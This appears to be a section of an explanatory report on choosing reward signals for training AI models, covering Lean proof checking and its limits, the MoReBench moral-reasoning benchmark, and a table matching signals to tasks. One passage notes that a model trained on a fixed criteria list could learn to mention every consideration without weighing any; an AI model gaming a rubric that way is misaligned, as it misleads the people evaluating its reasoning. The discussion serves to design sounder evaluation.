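In some fields a program can replace the rater entirely. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, so a proof with an omitted step fails. Fatigue and confident wording don't affect the result. Yang and colleagues group this formal acceptance with running a program or finishing a game, as rewards that come from an environment rather than from someone's opinion. They add that people may still have written the rules or references behind such rewards.

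The proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. If someone uses natural numbers in a theorem about a shop's profits, every loss becomes a profit of zero. The proof may be flawless, but the theorem doesn't correctly describe a shop that loses money. A statement can also include contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

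People therefore still have to judge the statement and its definitions, though this usually takes far less reading than the proof would. A developer can test the raters by planting errors in statements, just as with reasoning traces. The larger difficulty is that someone has to translate the problem into Lean, which is impossible for most of what a policy forecast or a research plan contains. Even there, a program can check the calculations and leave raters more time for the rest.

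### When several answers are defensible

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, and people who dislike a verdict tend to find fault with the reasoning behind it. *MoReBench* scores the reasoning rather than the verdict. Each of its 1,000 moral scenarios has a list of what experts consider essential to include in the reasoning or to avoid, with more than 23,000 criteria in total. The criteria cover identifying the moral considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving recommendations that someone can act on. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it decides for itself. Another 150 examples test whether a model can reason within each of five major ethical theories.

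Models' performance in mathematics, code and science did not predict how well they did on these criteria, nor did the usual relationship between a model's size and its ability. A developer therefore can't assume a model that reasons well about mathematics will also reason well about ethics. Models also favoured particular theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences for overall happiness, and Kant's ethics of duty. The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of common training methods.

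Lists like these could help raters catch the errors they miss most. A rater who has to look for a named consideration is more likely to notice that it is missing than one who is asked whether the reasoning seems good, though this is an inference from the experiments on missing steps. Experts would have to spend time writing a list for every scenario, and experts with different moral views might write different lists. Training on a fixed list is also risky because a model could learn to mention every consideration without weighing any of them. Developers who train on some criteria should keep others back for testing.

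### Matching the signal to the task

Which signal to use depends mainly on what someone other than the rater can check.

| Situation | Example | Signal to train on | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result checkable now | Competition problems, code with good tests | The result. Multiply it by a score for the reasoning if the reasoning also has to be sound. | Read a sample of right answers for trace errors |
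| Result delayed | Forecasts, advice about iron supplements | Verdicts on specific, checkable features of each step, then results as they arrive | Store the ratings and compare them with the results |
| Steps checkable, result unknown | A proof of an open problem | A proof checker if someone can formalise the problem, otherwise experts who review a separate model's list of flaws | Check that the formal statement means what it should, or test the experts with planted errors |
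| Neither checkable | Moral dilemmas, many research plans | Expert criteria for each case, with only a short period of training | Keep some criteria back, compare two panels of experts, and repeat the audit during training |
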